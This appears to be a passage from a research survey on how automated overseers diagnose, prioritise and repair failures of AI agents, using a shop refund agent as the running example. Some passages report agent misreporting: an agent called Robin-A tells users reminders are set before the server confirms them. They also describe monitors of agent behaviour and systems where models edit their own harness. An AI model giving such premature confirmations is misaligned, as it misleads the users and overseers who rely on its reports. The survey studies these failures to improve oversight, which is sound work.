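A diagnosing model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The simulator restores everything to the moment before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. Unlike in the definition by Zhang and colleagues, nobody assumes that the later steps go right. Because the agent might have recovered anyway, the researchers also replay its original action from the same point. The score, which they call causal repair, is

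ρ = (successes with the new action ÷ k) − (successes with the original action ÷ k)

with k = 5 continuations of each kind. If opening page two of the order list led to five successes and repeating the original step led to one, the score would be 5/5 − 1/5, or 80 percentage points.

The second term matters because a single success after a fix could easily be luck. When Canale and Soulis replayed runs from a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

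The test had 13 models diagnose 62 recurring agent failures, which averaged 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the test doesn't establish which model diagnoses best. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

In one late-delivery case, the agent issued a series of refunds, but its follow-up email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email, and four or five of each model's five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash misdiagnosed the problem and changed the amount of the last refund instead. All five of its continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original refund.

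A successful replay shows where a run could still be saved, which may be well after the mistake began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can save the run, but a persistent fix needs a correction that also applies to later customers, such as "read the policy first" rather than "pay this customer 40".

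Replay also needs an accurate copy of the original situation. Canale and Soulis check that every earlier tool result comes back identical, which is possible because their simulator is deterministic, whereas a real shop's stock and prices change constantly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends comparing the restored run with the live one, and notes that two earlier replay methods, Causal Agent Replay and REFLECT, have no reported measure of how accurately they restored the original situation. A single pair of reruns isn't enough because the agent's choices vary, a limitation that *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) acknowledges in its own examples.

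A version that takes less computation stops after one decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits what the model sees at one point and samples the model's next action several times. This would show, without sending any money, whether a new instruction makes the refund agent open page two, but not whether the agent then pays the right amount.

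### What the accuracy figures measure

Many benchmarks compare a diagnosis with a step that somebody labelled as the cause, and these labels can make the task look easier than it is. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench test that Advani used. The agent had taken an action that made the correct outcome impossible in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others it had given up, so the researchers labelled the point where it stopped, which is usually at the end of the run.

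A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three groups of runs. No method the researchers tested on those groups did better. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. The models did poorly partly because of a disagreement about what counts as the decisive step. When the researchers told one judge that giving up counted, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%.

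The proportion of failures with a decisive step varies widely between tests. For GPT-4.1 on the telecoms tasks of tau2-bench, it was 87.4%. On Who&When, the best published results for naming the decisive step are 52% on the generated systems and 28% on the hand-built one. These results show real skill, since always naming the first step scores 16% on the generated systems and always naming the last scores 12% on the hand-built one.

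Other researchers avoid hindsight by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know what caused each failure. Inserting errors can leave clues, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where the errors were. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs have more than one acceptable answer. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the errors agents make on their own, such as stopping after page one.

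### Can a model diagnose itself?

A model that reviews its own work has to notice a failure, find the mistake and correct it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a paper titled "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location". No one tells the refund agent where its mistake is. At the end of the kettle conversation, it has a payment receipt, a sent email and no reason to review its work.

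Canale and Soulis measured how much it helps to know that a run failed. They compared models diagnosing known failures with live supervisors, which don't know how the run will end. A supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one per run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing and 30.6 when supervising the same runs live. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models in the comparison showed no clear difference between the two roles, so the value of outside feedback seems to depend on the model.

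The same experiment gives some indirect evidence on whether a model can diagnose its own failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, was the working agent in 41 of the 62 failed runs. As a live supervisor, it raised success on those 62 runs by 43.5 percentage points, close to the best supervisor's 45.5. Repairing all 21 runs by other models would have added only about 34 points, so it must have repaired some of its own model's failures. It also intervened in all 62 runs, so there is no sign that self-preference made it approve its own model's work.

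This is encouraging, but the supervisor was a fresh copy with a different prompt and a large reasoning budget. An agent that reviews itself in the middle of a conversation still has its earlier conclusions in its context. Canale and Soulis did not set out to compare self-review with review by a fresh copy, and their result is weak evidence about other models.

A separate model can also be bad at diagnosis. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B to judge runs by a Llama agent. It called 99% of them failures, and its confidence ranked them no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.43. A monitor that used the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes just before each action, scored 0.79. It compared them with activations from successful runs and needed no examples of failure. So the agent's internal state can contain signs of trouble that a judge reading the conversation misses.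 On runs without any tool error, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.62. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

For the shop, giving the diagnosing model evidence that the agent didn't write is probably more important than choosing a different model from the agent's. For example, the payment records show a refund of 25 for an order that the customer kept. Any competent model can start its diagnosis from that record, including a fresh copy of the model that the refund agent uses.

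### Faults outside the agent

Some failures aren't caused by the agent's decisions. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs from a test of tool use and set aside 12 because the agent hadn't caused the failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

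The overseer can test for an external fault by changing the agent's surroundings but not the agent itself. For example, if the agent succeeds after the overseer corrects the policy page, the page was at fault.

| Fault | What the trace shows | Test in a copy of the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores good data | The policy tool returns 30 days and the agent writes 14 | Rerun with new instructions | Change the instructions |
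| Bad source data | The policy tool itself returns 14 days | Rerun with a corrected page | Ask the page's owner to correct it |
| Missing tool | The customer wants an exchange and the agent has no way to arrange one | Rerun with an exchange tool | Ask engineers for the tool and send exchanges to staff until then |
| Ambiguous request | The customer has returned two kettles and asks for one refund | Rerun with a clearer request | Tell the agent to ask which one she means |

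It isn't always clear whether the agent or something outside it caused a failure. In the original kettle run, the customer didn't say which kettle she meant, so the shop could blame her request. But page two, which the agent never looked at, would have shown the return against the full-price order. Zhang and colleagues' experts had the same problem with web searches, and had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it.

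A failed search for a repair doesn't prove that the fault is external. Canale and Soulis allowed only one replacement action, and some of the five runs that no model could repair may have contained several independent mistakes.

Blaming the agent for an external fault can create a new fault in the agent. Suppose the policy page wrongly gives the returns window as 14 days, and the overseer responds by adding "the returns window is 30 days" to the agent's instructions. The refunds come out right, the alarm stops and nobody corrects the page. When the shop next changes its returns window, the added instruction will be out of date.

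## How does it decide what to fix first?

The overseer usually diagnoses more faults than it can repair at once. Every repair takes computation, testing and sometimes an engineer's time, so the shop has to decide which faults to fix first. Ranking them by business impact means estimating what each fault costs and comparing that with the cost of the repair and its chance of working.

### The arithmetic of impact

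The expected loss from a fault in one week is

L = n × p × m × c

where n is the number of sessions in the week, p the share of sessions in which the fault occurs, m the number of people or later steps that each occurrence affects, and c the cost for each of them. If a repair costs k and works with probability q, the loss avoided in the first week per dollar of repair is

V = q × L / k

Suppose the shop now has 10,000 sessions a week and three known faults. Fault A slows down 30% of sessions, fault B causes wrong refunds in 1%, and fault C leaks customer data once in 50,000 sessions. Here m is 1 because the costs below already include everyone affected.

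| Fault | Occurrences per week | Cost of each | Expected weekly loss | Cost of repair | Chance that it works | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow sessions | 3,000 | $0.20 | $600 | $100 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| B: wrong refunds | 100 | $40 | $4,000 | $500 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| C: data leak | 0.2 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The faults rank A, B, C by frequency and C, B, A by expected loss. They rank A, B, C again by loss avoided per dollar spent on repair, because slow sessions are cheap to repair and the repair usually works.

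The best order depends on the budget. With $600, the shop can repair the slow sessions and the wrong refunds and avoid an expected $2,540 a week. With $2,000, it would do better to repair only the leak, which avoids $3,000. A program that worked down the per-dollar list would spend $600 on the other two faults first and have too little left for the leak.

Counting only one week's gain also favours cheap repairs, since the shop pays for a repair once and benefits for as long as it lasts. After one week, the expected gain minus the cost of repair is $1,500 for the wrong refunds, $1,000 for the leak and $440 for the slow sessions. After four weeks, it is $10,000 for the leak, $7,500 for the wrong refunds and $2,060 for the slow sessions.

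The formula also leaves out any harm the repair does. Suppose the overseer speeds up the agent by having it skip a lookup, and this causes one extra wrong refund in every 1,000 sessions. The ten extra wrong refunds a week cost $400, which cuts the expected gain from $540 to $140. The repair that looked best now avoids $1.40 in losses per dollar spent, slightly less than repairing the leak does.

### Counting faults instead of symptoms

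One mistake can make several later steps go wrong. In the kettle conversation, the agent chose the wrong order, so the policy check, the payment and the email were wrong too. An overseer that counted every faulty step would find four problems and might rank the email as highly as the choice of order.

*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes software that traces a failed check back through its dependencies to a root failure and lists the later failures under it, so developers can review the roots first. A root is a good place to start looking but may not be the true cause.

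In STRACE, Chang and colleagues measure severity by the share of runs that fail after a module reports an error. This can mislead an overseer that uses it alone. If the identity check reports errors in 20 runs a week and 90% of those runs fail, it accounts for at most 18 failures. If the order list reports errors in 200 runs and 30% of those fail, it may account for 60, even though its errors rank as less severe. STRACE therefore also considers how often a pattern recurs. Neither measure includes how much harm a failure does.

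Chang and colleagues tested whether selecting failures is worthwhile. With selection, the improved agent solved 56% of its test tasks, and one round of optimisation cost $2.96. Without selection, the agent solved 46% and the round cost $8.45. The original agent had solved 48%, so learning from unselected failures brought no benefit. The saving in cost is a clearer result than the gain in tasks solved. The paper's related scaling experiment used 50 tasks, and if this one did too, the gap between 56% and 46% is only five tasks.

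Dependencies can also decide the order of repairs. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a systematic review, describes scheduling methods that account for how severe each bug is, how bugs depend on each other, and how busy the developers are. In the shop, the overseer might not be able to tell whether new instructions would stop the wrong refunds until engineers fix the order tool.

### Ratings in place of dollars

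Many faults have no obvious price. Engineers in aerospace, car-making and medical devices rank possible failures with failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team lists the ways in which a system could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection rating means that the failure is likely to escape notice. Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

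RPN = S × O × D

In *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, for example, nine team members independently rated each possible failure, then met to agree on final ratings. By convention, a number above 125 requires corrective action.

The standard objection is that these ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* illustrates this with a doctor who rates patients' improvement from 1 to 5. A 4 is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good, as multiplying the ratings would assume.

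The numbers used to label severity levels can change the ranking. Suppose one fault has severity 4 and occurrence 2, another has 3 for both, and their detection ratings are equal. The products of severity and occurrence are 8 and 9, so the second fault comes first. If the team had labelled the higher severity level 5 instead of 4, the products would be 10 and 9 and the order would reverse, even with the same assessment of both faults.

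Very different faults can also get the same number, as *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* points out. A rare disaster (severity 10, occurrence 1) ties with a constant nuisance (severity 1, occurrence 10). Three ratings from 1 to 10 allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products. The dollar formula doesn't have this problem, because $40 really is 200 times $0.20, but it needs reliable figures.

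Engineers have responded in different ways. Guidelines from the American and German car industries use a lookup table called Action Priority. The team looks up its combination of the three ratings and reads off a priority of high, medium or low. Whoever writes the table still has to decide whether a rare but disastrous failure outranks a constant minor one, but anyone can read that decision and dispute it. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from medical physics, keeps the multiplied number for continuity, but uses it only to compare possible changes to a procedure, not as a measurement of physical risk.

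Some AI tools still rank failures by a calculated score. *CART* (2026) presents a method, also called CART, for provoking and ranking failures in language models. A model judge rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads) and reproducibility. It also gives a confidence rating, which CART rescales to a maximum of 5. CART then takes a weighted average of the four numbers and uses it to sort the failures into four priority levels.

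Averaging ordinal ratings raises the same objection as multiplying them, and the weights can change which fault ranks first. Suppose the judge rates its confidence at 5 for two faults. On the other three factors, the last of which is reproducibility, it gives a rare leak 5, 5 and 1, and slow sessions 1, 4 and 5. With equal weights, the leak scores 4.0 and the slow sessions 3.75. If reproducibility counts double, the slow sessions lead by 4.0 to 3.4. CART reasonably lets the company that uses it set the weights, but the company has to realise that this can decide which fault is fixed first.

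### Four levels of severity

Boston and colleagues adapted FMEA for monitoring agents. They kept severity and probability but replaced detection with exposure, which covers how many parts of the system a failure affects and for how long. Their four severity levels come from MIL-STD-882E, an American military safety standard, and each level has its own response.

| Level | Consequence | Response |
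|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The failure compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and alert people immediately |
| L2, critical | The result is materially wrong or misses something important | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the result |
| L3, marginal | The result is worse but still usable | People check a sample from time to time |
| L4, negligible | The failure has little effect on operations | Software handles it or leaves it for later |

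In the shop, the leak would probably be L1, the wrong refunds L2 and the slow sessions L3.

Boston and colleagues applied the levels to the 10,453 findings from their synthetic audits. Their rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automated tracking and 243 critical ones to people, so people had to read only about one in 43 findings. The monitors reported no findings at the other two levels.

The experiment is a weak test of FMEA because the rules used only severity. Boston and colleagues explain that a single synthetic system couldn't supply realistic figures for probability and exposure. Each monitor also came with a suggested severity, so much of the sorting repeated what its designers had already decided. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from stray system files that the simulator had counted as documents. Only 23 of the findings that reached people concerned the agent's behaviour.

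The larger problem is among the findings rated marginal. One monitor produced 10,057 of them, nearly all of the experiment's output, because the agent read every document as an invoice. Boston and colleagues advise teams to repair such defects first, but their rules sent this one to automated tracking, where nobody would review it. This happened because each finding was rated separately and was marginal on its own, even though the underlying fault severely impaired the agent. Their design includes a step that groups failures into classes. If the experiment had rated each group as one fault, the defect might have reached a person.

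### Harms too rare to appear in the logs

The leak in the example occurs once in 50,000 sessions. The probability that a week of 10,000 sessions contains no leak is

(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

If the overseer estimates frequency from the past week's logs, it will put the expected loss from leaks at zero in about 82% of weeks. In another 16%, the logs contain exactly one leak and the estimate is $50,000, five times the true expected loss of $10,000. The estimates are right on average over many weeks, but no single week's estimate is close to the true figure. The shop would need about 15 weeks of logs to have a 95% chance of capturing at least one leak, and an evaluator would still have to recognise it.

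The overseer might try to infer the risk of rare disasters from common mistakes. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested a version of this idea on 21 openly available models, using 10,000 factual questions and a severity scale from 0 to 4. Wang borrowed a formula from earthquake research:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time. But with each extra point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek (b = 0.655) and about 13 times rarer for Ministral (b = 1.122). Someone looking at a dashboard that showed only the error rate would not see this difference.

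Wang then used errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The predictions were clearly too low for 17 of the 21 models and clearly too high for none. So an overseer that extrapolates from ordinary conversations may well underestimate the worst failures. The evidence is indirect, since the models answered questions and took no actions. Also, most of their error counts didn't follow the straight line that the formula assumes.

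Another approach is to take rare harms out of the ranking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate an agent's safety as

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The last term is the average severity of the violations that occur. A model judge looks for broken rules, and each violation counts as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks. A high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas the leak in the example costs 250,000 times as much as a slow session.

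Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average so that frequent good behaviour can't hide rare catastrophes. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. The shop could similarly require a repair for every known way of leaking data, regardless of its score per dollar, and rank only the remaining faults.

That rule works only for leaks that somebody has thought of. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists and software developers asked language models to suggest failures that earlier reviews of a clinical system might have missed. An overseer could add failures suggested this way to its list before they happen, but it would have to guess how likely they are.

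### Where the figures come from

The ranking depends heavily on the cost of a leak, which is the least certain figure in the example. If a leak costs $50,000, repairing it avoids $1.50 in losses for each dollar spent. The repair would tie with fixing the wrong refunds at about $133,000 and with fixing the slow sessions at $180,000. If the true cost is four times the $50,000 estimate, the leak is ranked last when it should be first.

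Errors of that size are plausible if a language model makes the estimate. In a manual audit, Wang found that 33.5% of the model judges' ratings at the middle of the severity scale were too high, compared with 13.7% for human raters. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and models rated the same mistakes in descriptions. People rated a wrong colour about 20 points less serious than a wrong age, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same. GPT-4o's ratings also rose by about 32 points when it saw only text, whereas people's ratings hardly changed. An overseer might therefore rate a fault differently depending on whether it reads a summary or sees the customer's screen.

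Models don't always exaggerate. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a model adjusts the severity of security misconfigurations. The model mostly lowered low-severity findings to "informational" and raised none to high or critical. The shop therefore can't correct for the bias by lowering every estimate.

A ranking also depends on whose losses it counts. The $50,000 might cover only the shop's legal costs and lost business. If its customers lost another $150,000 to fraud, repairing the leak would avoid $6 of harm per dollar and come first. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with wrong refunds. The customer with the kettles received 25 instead of 40, so the shop's accounts show a saving of 15. Unless the formula includes customers' losses, an overseer that minimises the shop's losses would repair overpayments and leave underpayments alone.

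Faults that are easy to measure also tend to rank higher. Software times every session automatically, but it can identify a wrong refund only by comparing the payment with the orders, and a leak may go unnoticed for months. After a few hundred sessions, the overseer knows whether a repair has made the agent faster. But a week without a leak is weak evidence that a repair worked, because 82% of weeks have no leak even without a repair. If the overseer then discounts uncertain estimates, which seems prudent, the leak drops even further down the list.

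Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* lets business owners define improvement by setting targets for accuracy, speed, cost and business results. In the simplest search it describes, software keeps the first change that improves the results without breaking a constraint. This search doesn't need to rank faults, but it favours changes whose benefits appear quickly. Salesforce acknowledges that a poor target, such as cases closed instead of cases resolved, can reward worse service. The paper gives no formula for weighing one target against another.

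### Comparing automated rankings with experts

No published study appears to have compared an overseer's ranking of an agent's faults with an expert ranking, or checked whether following the overseer's ranking improved business results. Boston and colleagues made no such comparison, and Kartik and colleagues didn't test whether the priorities AgentCompass recommends for each trace were right. The closest measure Kartik and colleagues reported is the correlation between AgentCompass's overall quality scores and human scores, which was 0.43 on research tasks and 0.41 on programming tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They argue that the correlation is modest partly because AgentCompass finds real errors that people missed. Testing that explanation would require people to score the traces again after seeing the extra errors.

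The closest evidence comes from computer security. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 384 real software vulnerabilities, using a method from Carnegie Mellon University and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. Applying it means judging whether attackers are already using a vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, how much technical damage it does, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing. A decision tree turns these judgements into one of four decisions, from "track" to "act".

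All four models overstated the risk, and a ranking that marks too many faults as urgent doesn't help a team choose which to fix first. Only Gemini Flash 1.5 got most decisions right, with about 22,200 correct decisions and 11,900 false alarms across many trials. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, only DeepSeek R1 reached even "fair" agreement with the official labels.

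The test also provides little evidence about business impact. CISA's labels cover only the technical questions, so Al Haddad and colleagues set the answers about mission and wellbeing themselves, for an imaginary power plant, supermarket and leisure centre. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preliminary Security Risk Analysis* (2024), a model with extra training for the task beat six of seven human experts, while a general-purpose model did worse than the experts. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with the verdicts of two specialists. The scores matched the verdicts in 78% to 87% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The specialists judged only whether each dialogue was harmful, so the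 comparison doesn't show whether the model ranked the harms correctly.

Agreement with experts would not prove that a ranking is good, either. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews systems that learn to reproduce experts' past risk priority numbers. Such a system can save time, but it also learns the experts' mistakes. For example, experts who have never seen a leak may rate one as too unlikely to matter.

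The shop could gather better evidence by recording the expected saving before each repair and comparing it with the payment records a month later. Wrong refunds happen 100 times a week, so a month of records would be enough for a useful comparison. The leak occurs only about ten times a year, so even a repair that halved its frequency could take years to confirm.

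## What can it change, and how?

Once the overseer has chosen a fault to fix, it can often do so in several places. The kettle customer got the wrong refund because the agent stopped after one page of her orders. The overseer could remind the agent about page two during the conversation, add a rule to its instructions, change the order tool so that it returns every page, or retrain the model. Any of these might produce the right refund, but they differ in how many later customers they affect and how easily the shop can reverse them.

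### From one conversation to the model's weights

| Change | What the overseer edits | Example | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance or a retry | The text of the current run | Add "there is a second page" to the order tool's reply | Until the run ends | The agent itself hasn't changed |
| Instructions | The text that the model reads in every run | Delete the stale "14 days" line | Until the next edit | Restore the old text |
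| Memory | Saved notes that the agent looks up when they seem relevant | Save "some customers buy the same item twice, so compare order numbers" | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note and any later notes that build on it |
| Tools | The programs that the agent calls | Have the order tool return every page at once | Until the next version | Restore the old version and check whatever else uses the tool |
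| Workflow and harness code | The order of the steps and the code that enforces it | Block payments until the agent has read every page | Until the next version | Restore the old code and any parts that changed to fit the new code |
| Model weights | The numbers inside the model | Train the model on corrected refund conversations | Until the shop replaces the model | Return to a saved copy, which also loses everything else the training taught |

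The order is approximate. A bad note in memory can be harder to find than a bad instruction, because the note appears in only some conversations. Weights come last because nobody can directly delete one wrong lesson from them. Pioneer Agent, covered in a later section, makes its repairs by retraining.

Undoing a change to the agent doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. The payment tool can't take money back, so even a hint that lasts for one conversation can cause a permanent loss.

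The overseer also has to decide whether changing the harness would help. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) suggests comparing the model's reasoning with what happened in several runs. If the refund agent decides to open page two but the tool ignores the request, the fault is in the tool. If the agent reads both pages and still picks the wrong kettle on every attempt, the model is probably too weak, and the paper advises against editing the harness.

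### Intervening while the agent works

ResonAct changes only the current run. Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, built it at IBM for teams of agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, gives work to specialists. It calculates running measures from the stream of events, such as each tool's failure rate and the number of steps so far. One measure, the agent loop index, is the share of calls that go to a specialist already called in the same run:

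L = repeated calls ÷ all calls

If the shop's orchestrator calls an orders specialist four times and a payments specialist once, three of the five calls are repeats, so L is 0.6. The agents may be stuck in a loop, or the customer may have asked about four orders. Chintada and colleagues acknowledge that a high L doesn't prove anything is wrong.

A single bad reading doesn't trigger a response. Let d_k be 1 if a measure breaks its rule at check *k* and 0 if it doesn't. The failure signal is stable only after *r* bad readings in a row:

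S_k = d_k × d_{k−1} × … × d_{k−r+1}

With *r* = 3, the readings 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 trigger a response only at the sixth check. A larger *r* filters out more of the brief disturbances but delays the response.

A language model then reads the recent events and describes the probable failure. The next component decides whether to intervene, which agent or tool to target, what strategy to use, what guidance to give and whether to allow a retry. ResonAct adds the guidance to the agent's prompt before its next call. In the shop, the guidance might be "the order lookup keeps failing, so use the backup lookup and try once more".

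Chintada and colleagues tested ResonAct with two small models, Granite-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one test, a team of ten agents received 600 sales requests, about 60% of them designed to provoke failures. The other test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps.

| Test and model | Tasks completed without ResonAct | Tasks completed with ResonAct | Healthy runs wrongly flagged |
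|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Granite | 80.8% | 88.0% | 53.8% |
| Sales, Qwen | 73.7% | 83.7% | 51.2% |
| AppWorld, Granite | 2.0% | 7.1% | 73.0% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 11.3% | 16.1% | 41.7% |

Completion rose in all four cases, and average running time rose by at most 14%. But the gains may have come from retrying rather than from the diagnosis. With Granite on the sales test, ResonAct started 44 retries and 43 succeeded, which could account for the whole increase in completed tasks, from 485 to 528. The study did not compare ResonAct with a plain retry that included no guidance.

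Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. For Granite on AppWorld, the published detection rates fit 131 failed runs and 37 healthy ones. The reported 32% recovery rate would then mean 42 repaired runs, but the 7.1% completion rate means only 12 of the 168 tasks succeeded.

False alarms matter less than they would for a persistent fix, because unnecessary guidance disappears when the run ends. ResonAct's operational measures would also miss the stale refund line, since no tool fails and no agent repeats itself. IBM has connected ResonAct to its watsonx Orchestrate product as a technical preview, which so far detects failures but doesn't act on them.

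### Carrying a diagnosis into the next attempt

In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their system with a plain retry. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-max on 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then gave it up to three more attempts at each of the 123 tasks it failed, with different kinds of help.

AgentTether divides a failed run into steps, each consisting of what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the result. It builds a graph by linking consecutive steps, as well as steps that share something, such as an order record or an error. Two detectors then flag unusual parts of the graph. One compares the run with patterns learned from 21,143 successful runs on other kinds of task, and the other flags steps that differ from the rest of the run. A language model reads the flagged parts, works backwards along the links and states what the root cause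 was, at which step the run went wrong and how to recover.

AgentTether puts this guidance at the start of the next attempt. In the kettle case, the guidance might be "read every page of orders before choosing one". It names the kind of correction but leaves out exact values, so the agent doesn't just copy an answer. A record of earlier attempts lists which problems the agent has fixed and which remain.

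Agents tend to stop following such guidance as they work. Zhao and colleagues examined 173 attempts that began with a diagnosis. Just after receiving it, 99% of the agents were following it. By the fifth tool call, only 71% had followed it throughout, and by the thirteenth, fewer than half had.

AgentTether therefore also monitors the new attempt. After a tool returns a result or the agent writes a reply, it checks for repeated calls, missing corrections and drift from the goal. If the refund agent is about to pay without having opened page two, AgentTether can add a reminder to the latest tool result. It limits how often it intervenes and stops once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

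| Help with the new attempts | Tasks repaired, of 123 | Banking tasks repaired, of 83 | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain retry) | 53 | 22 | 1,376,000 |
| The benchmark's verdict on the failed run | 48 | 17 | 1,387,000 |
| The agent's own reflection on its failure | 55 | 22 | 1,356,000 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 74 | 39 | 1,153,000 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis and reminders | 85 | 49 | 1,197,000 |

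Retrying alone repaired 43% of the failures, so any claim of self-repair should be tested against a plain retry. The agent's own reflections repaired almost no additional failures. AgentTether's diagnosis repaired 21 more tasks than a plain retry, and the reminders repaired another 11.

The evidence for the reminders comes almost entirely from banking, which has the longest tasks. Adding reminders there repaired 13 tasks that the diagnosis alone had not, but lost three that it had, a statistically significant difference. In the retail and airline tasks, reminders repaired three more and lost two. The agent received an average of 29 reminders in each of the three lost banking tasks, compared with 11 in each of the 13 newly repaired ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that repeated warnings about a necessary action can make the agent change its plan instead of carrying it out. With GPT-5.4 as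 the agent, reminders raised the number of repaired banking tasks only from 52 to 56 out of 86.

The graph was better at finding the right region than the right step. The suspicious parts contained the earliest wrong action in 56 of 78 banking failures. But the most suspicious step was typically 5.5 steps from that action, hardly better than the 6 steps for a simple rule that favours recent steps. Selecting useful evidence for the language model may matter more than pinpointing the error.

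This method would be harder to use in a live shop. The benchmark's grading identified the failed runs and ended the attempts after a success, but a shop often doesn't know that a refund was wrong. A second attempt can't take back the 25 the agent has already paid. AgentTether also doesn't make a persistent fix.

### Editing only a marked section

*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a program that reads another agent's recent log, usually covering a day, and proposes lasting changes. Fixed rules give each event an emotion label, such as "relief" for a success or "frustration" for a failure, and an intensity that halves every 12 hours. The labels work as severity ratings, which VIGIL uses to sort recent behaviour into strengths, opportunities and failures (called "roses", "buds" and "thorns").

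VIGIL then rewrites one marked section of the agent's instructions. If the edit changes even one byte of another section, the core identity, VIGIL abandons it. The shop could put the refund limit in the core and let VIGIL rewrite the advice on reading order lists. VIGIL proposes code changes to a developer as patches with an explanation, but doesn't apply them. It also saves the new instructions as a separate file, so it doesn't alter a running agent.

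The evidence is one case study of a synthetic agent, Robin-A, with a trace of 12 events. Robin-A told users their reminders were set before the server had confirmed them. After changes to its instructions and code, premature messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8. The rerun tested both changes together, so it can't show which one worked. The delay figures are also doubtful, because Cruz notes that the original log mixed two time formats, which made calculated delays unreliable.

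When VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed during the test, VIGIL reported the faulty function call, suggested two corrections and continued with a simpler diagnosis. A person applied the correction to the tool. Cruz presents the study as an example of self-repair because of this episode, and claims that the process needed no external intervention after writing that someone "manually corrected" the error.

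### Agents that edit their own harness

Several systems from 2026 go further and let a model rewrite the harness. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), three models each edit the harness they work in. Software first groups failed runs with the same cause, so that the model doesn't respond to isolated mistakes. The model reads a summary of these groups and writes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The software tests every edit on two sets of tasks but shows the model evidence from only one. It keeps an edit if the score rises on at least one set and falls on neither, then merges the edits it kept and starts another round.

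The success rate on the held-back tasks rose for every model on all three benchmarks:

| Model | Command-line tasks | Software repair | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% to 61.9% | 34.8% to 40.9% | 45.6% to 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% to 38.1% | 18.2% to 39.4% | 20.0% to 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% to 57.1% | 48.5% to 50.0% | 41.1% to 77.8% |

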